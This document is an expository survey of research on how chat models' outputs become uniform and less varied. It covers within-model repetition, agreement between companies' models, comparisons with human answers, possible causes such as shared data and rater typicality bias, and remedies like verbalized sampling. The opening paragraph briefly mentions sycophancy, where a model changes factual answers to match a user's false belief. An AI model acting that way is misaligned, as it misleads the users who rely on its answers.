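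For false answers, those boundaries apply more to what the model says by default than to what it can say when asked. A novelist may ask for a character who believes that muscle turns into fat, and a teacher may ask for the usual argument for that belief in order to rebut it. But if a user only mentions the belief while asking a factual question, a model that adopts it is being sycophantic. High steerability in a test can therefore be a warning sign if the model also changes its factual answers to suit the user.

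Developers want the model to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for poison recipes, however explicitly the user asks. This loss of steerability is intended, and restoring every lost alternative would undo the safety training. The model still has to recognise which answers are dangerous, so that it can tell a request for a poison from a question about which household chemicals to keep apart.

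## Sameness in deployed chat models

When a user asks for a metaphor or a business name without further instructions, a chat model gives its default kind of answer. Asking again may produce almost the same answer, and so may asking a different company's model. These are separate problems because a model could constantly repeat itself and still differ from every other model.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected about 26,000 requests from real conversations with GPT-4, each with many possible good answers, and chose 100 for their main tests. They sampled 50 responses to each of these from each of 25 models, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, and compared the responses by the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

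### Repetition within a model and agreement between models

In 79 per cent of cases, a single model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, had an average similarity of 0.81, and both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a phone case. Two other models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, but both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so the match is not evidence that models from different companies agree.

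For scale, Jiang and colleagues note that responses to unrelated requests have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Answers to the same request easily exceed this baseline because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter baseline of responses to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the first comparison suggests.

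The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the responses formed a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the comparisons in 2,150 responses that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models. Rivers appeared in 90.2 per cent and weaving in 3.3 per cent. In 750 responses from 15 newer models made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, rivers appeared in 80.5 per cent. The answers were thus more concentrated than the two groups on the plot suggest, though time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

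### Comparisons with people

People also compare time to a river, so we need human answers to judge whether models are unusually narrow. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) found that 20 leading models produced significantly less variety than human writers, and that larger models were often less varied than smaller ones in the same family. The benchmark includes requests such as rolling an imaginary 20-sided die, and it measures variety by grouping equivalent responses and counting the groups. According to *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), people labelled 1,100 pairs of responses to establish what counts as equivalent.

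*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions on tasks where predictability is a disadvantage. When asked for random numbers, the post-trained models favoured 7. In games such as rock-paper-scissors, they became almost fully predictable in some positions, which an opponent could exploit. In creative writing, they tended to write pleasant but less original text. Models that did better on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks.

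The widest recent comparison, *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), avoids the problems of embeddings by using single-word answers. It tested 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", running each prompt up to eight times per model. For 20 of the prompts, earlier psychological studies had recorded people's first answers.

| Answer | Share of people | Share of model answers |
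|---|---|---|
| Tree: oak | 31% | 95% |
| Occupation: doctor | 33% | 32% |
| Fruit: orange | 14% | 0.4% |
| Vegetable: tomato | 11% | 0.2% |
| Country: United States | 66% | 0.2% |

On average, the most common answer made up 69 per cent of the models' answers and 36 per cent of the people's. Repetition within each model doesn't explain the gap. When Parikh counted only each model's most frequent answer on the 14 prompts with full human data, the models gave the equivalent of 2.2 different answers and the people 8.9. The one-word limit doesn't explain it either, because "oak" was just as common without the limit.

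The human figures are also limited, because they come from American undergraduates around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could. A broader group would probably have given more varied answers, which would make the gap larger.

### Are models becoming more alike?

Three studies from 2026 reached different results. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average embedding distance between models from different providers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

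*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied 25 measures of content, wording and layout to 15 open models from 2024 to 2026. Repetition within a model increased on 17 of the 22 measures where it changed significantly, but differences between models grew on 14 of the 21 measures where they changed. Embedding distance between models fell by 10 per cent, in line with Patel and colleagues' result, while the difference between models rose by 9.6 per cent on a measure that matches individual sentences.

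Sentence matching probably measures similarity in content better than whole-response embeddings do. Qiu and colleagues had people rate how similar 90 pairs of responses were in meaning, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with sentence matching and 0.42 with embedding similarity. Newer models may therefore be converging on the same broad themes while differing more in the details.

Parikh found that newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more conventional one-word answers than their predecessors, but that several recent Claude models gave less conventional ones. Once small and large models were compared separately, there was no clear trend across the six main families.

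### Why different companies' models agree

OpenAI's post-training directly affects only OpenAI's models, so it can't by itself make them agree with DeepSeek's or Google's. Other possible causes include companies pretraining on much of the same web text, using synthetic data written by the same models, or collecting preferences from similar raters. Jiang and colleagues leave the question open because developers don't publish their training details.

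Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, looked for the cause of this sameness in base models. When they asked three base models to complete a sentence about time, their comparisons varied. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", as an assistant might, 87 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's comparisons were to a river, while 85 per cent of Olmo 3 7B's and 76 per cent of Qwen3 8B's were to a thief. A model can therefore strongly favour one comparison before post-training, although the three models didn't all favour the same one.

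They also fine-tuned the Llama base model on most of LIMA's demonstrations and some metaphors about other topics. Adding one metaphor that used the comparison the model already made most often for a topic raised that comparison's share to between 48 and 92 per cent. The model needed five to seven copies of a metaphor comparing time to a sandwich before it learned that comparison. Fine-tuning on a few examples strengthened existing tendencies much more easily than it created new ones. This test covered five topics and one base model.

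Base models may also have learned from chatbot conversations and synthetic data, as Olmo 3's did, so these results don't show that web text is responsible. Simple word frequency is also a poor explanation. "Carrot" made up 92 per cent of the 828 answers to Parikh's request for a vegetable, and "potato", a more common word in English, appeared only 4 times.

Synthetic training data may pass a preference for a word from one model to another. When the prompt was just "Pick a word", 46 per cent of all the models' answers were "serendipity". The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never chose it in 199 valid answers, but the version fine-tuned on demonstrations chose it 14 per cent of the time. Parikh found the word in 395 of about 2.15 million training examples, some of which contained the output of an artificial random-word tool that returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. These findings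 don't prove that the preference spread this way.

The evidence on whether raters make models more alike differs by task. For one-word answers, OLMo 3.1 32B agreed with the other models' most common choice 23 per cent of the time before post-training, 54 per cent after fine-tuning on demonstrations, and 58 per cent after preference training. Most of the increase came before the model was trained on comparisons of responses. For longer responses, Qiu and colleagues found that the embedding distance between the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models fell from 0.252 after fine-tuning to 0.172 after DPO, a form of preference training. The Allen Institute developed both, so their shared methods and data may explain some of that drop.

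To separate the three causes, researchers could train a set of models that differ in one respect at a time:

| Suspected cause | What to vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared web text | Pretraining text, all written before chatbots | Models agree less when their pretraining text differs |
| Shared synthetic data | The models that write the demonstrations | Models agree most with others that had the same teacher |
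| Similar raters | The people whose preferences train the reward model | Models agree less after preference training with different raters |

None of these studies varied all three causes separately. The causes may also reinforce each other. For example, a teacher model might repeat a phrase that was already common on the web, and raters might then prefer it.

### A preference for familiar wording

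Raters from different backgrounds may still share a preference for familiar text. In 2025, Jiayi Zhang and others proposed this preference, which they called "typicality bias", as a cause of lost variety. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* summarises their account, which attributes the loss to the data as well as the training algorithm.

Suppose the reward for a response is its quality, u(y), plus α times the natural logarithm of its probability under the reference model. The number α measures how strongly raters favour probable text. Putting this reward into the formula for the RLHF optimum gives

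π*(y) = π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(u(y)/β) / Z

The bias therefore raises the reference probability to the power 1 + α/β before rescaling, so the more familiar of two equally good answers gains probability relative to the other.

If two equally good metaphors, a river and a sculptor, have reference probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, and α is 0.1, their rewards differ by 0.1 × ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.04. Raters would then choose the river only 51 per cent of the time.

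| Penalty strength β | Power 1 + α/β | River at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2 | 69% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 77% |
| 0.02 | 6 | 92% |

At the penalty strength OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a bias too small to notice in any one comparison could remove most of the variety in a model's responses.

A test of the bias has to compare responses of equal quality and check whether raters tend to choose the one to which a base model assigns a higher probability. Otherwise, raters may prefer probable text simply because it is clear or correct. Jiang and colleagues, who collected 25 ratings for each response, found that reward models' scores matched people's average ratings less well among responses of similar quality. A reward model can therefore favour one of two answers that people like equally, even if it has no bias towards familiar text.

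Typicality bias in comparisons can't explain the narrowing during fine-tuning on demonstrations. The people or models that write the demonstrations may also tend to choose familiar words, but that would be a separate cause of the narrowing.

#### Asking for a distribution

The same researchers proposed a prompting method called verbalized sampling. The user asks the model for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for a single joke. The user or a program then picks one at random according to the stated probabilities. Five copies of the same joke would be a poor reply, so even a model that strongly favours one joke has to produce others.

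When the method works, it shows that the model can still write the alternatives it produces this way, and that post-training has mainly made them rare in reply to the ordinary request. Others may be gone. The stated probabilities are also text that the model writes, so they may not match how often it would give each answer.

Asking for a list of answers may matter more than asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalized-sampling prompt with a simple request for all the answers the model could give. The questions had many valid answers, and models could give up to 100. GPT-4o's coverage was 77.6 per cent with verbalized sampling and 92.8 per cent with the simple request. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 89.3 and 92.4 per cent.

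### People who write with chat models

A chat model can improve each person's work while making a group's work more alike. If a hundred writers all receive the same good plot idea, each story may get better, but the collection will contain fewer plots. In an experiment published by Doshi and Hauser in 2024 and described by Patel and colleagues, stories by writers with access to AI-generated ideas received higher ratings for creativity and writing than stories by people working alone, but they were also more similar to one another.

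In a second study from 2024, cited by Schaeffer and colleagues, Padmakumar and He found that writing with an instruction-tuned model made people's texts less diverse in content. Parikh takes this as evidence that the effect comes from post-trained models in particular. Parikh also cites work in which people who used a language model to brainstorm didn't notice that their ideas had become more alike. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a tool preserves variety.

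It is less clear whether models are individually more creative than people. Patel and colleagues cite one study in which models beat people on standard creativity tests, including one that asks for unrelated words. A larger study, with 9,198 people, found that people did slightly better on that word test. In another study, "ocean" appeared in more than 90 per cent of the models' word lists. Scoring each list separately would not reveal this repetition.

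Good human comparisons are also getting harder to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online to answer three of the requests. They suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions, so they discarded them. Future experiments will have to verify that people in the group working without AI don't use it.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to change the sampling settings. Jiang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2 with min-p, a method that excludes tokens far less probable than the most likely one. Very high similarities became rarer, but 61 per cent of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. This fits the earlier finding that looser sampling has little effect on a chat model whose probabilities are already concentrated. Users may also be unable to change the settings. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, 47 of the 105 models showed no change in how much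 their answers varied.

Changing the prompt can have a larger effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of the request for a metaphor on 15 models. One told the model to avoid the comparison most language models would choose. The most effective wordings reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable responses from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and the researchers didn't test whether the metaphors were good.

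Asking for something unusual can also produce a new default. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 different fruits instead of 4, but durian and rambutan made up 78 per cent of the answers. Zhang and colleagues had more success when they showed a model its previous answers and asked for a different one, which removes the most obvious choices one by one.

Jiang and colleagues want developers to address the problem in training too, so that users don't have to find the right settings. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of min-p is little evidence about other methods, and that a company can add a better prompt to its product without retraining the model. But a prompt can only bring out alternatives that the model can still produce. The model's default behavior also stays the same wherever the prompt isn't used, including when a developer trains another model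 on its output.

Training can change the default itself. The reward bonuses described earlier gave large gains on simple tasks but much smaller ones in open-ended chat. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with special tokens that each call for a different kind of answer. *PRISM* (2026), unrelated to the test of contested values with the same name, also trains a model to vary its answers on demand. It reports that this kept solutions varied during later reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

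Raising the temperature for all requests adds variety but also makes factual errors more likely. A developer can instead use a prompt or a special token to ask for variety only where it is useful.

### Where sameness helps and where it costs

A narrow default is useful for facts, reliable code and refusals, as earlier sections explained. Refusals are also more effective when different companies' models refuse the same requests, because otherwise a person could switch to a model that complies.

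Comparing models' answers is less useful for catching mistakes when the models make the same errors. Suppose three models each get 10 per cent of questions wrong. All three will be wrong on one question in a thousand if their errors are independent, but on one in ten if their errors are identical, in which case comparing their answers will not reveal any mistakes. Similar wording can make shared errors harder to spot. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that explanations of exam answers by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were as similar in vocabulary as those by different OpenAI models.

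The harm from sameness is clearest when a person or organisation needs many different proposals. About 15 per cent of the open-ended requests that Jiang and colleagues collected asked for ideas, and 58 per cent asked for creative content. A novelist who needs one good opening may not mind if other users get something similar, but a publisher reading thousands of submissions will. *Forty Shades of Blue* lists scientific research and mathematical proofs as other cases.

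Simulating a population is harder still, because the researcher wants the mix of answers itself. In Parikh's data, two thirds of the American students named their own country first, while the models almost never named the United States. Raising the temperature until the answers look diverse would not fix this, because a simulation needs the right proportions as well as variety. Telling the model where each simulated person lives might correct the answers to this question, but the researcher would still need answers from real people to check the other questions.
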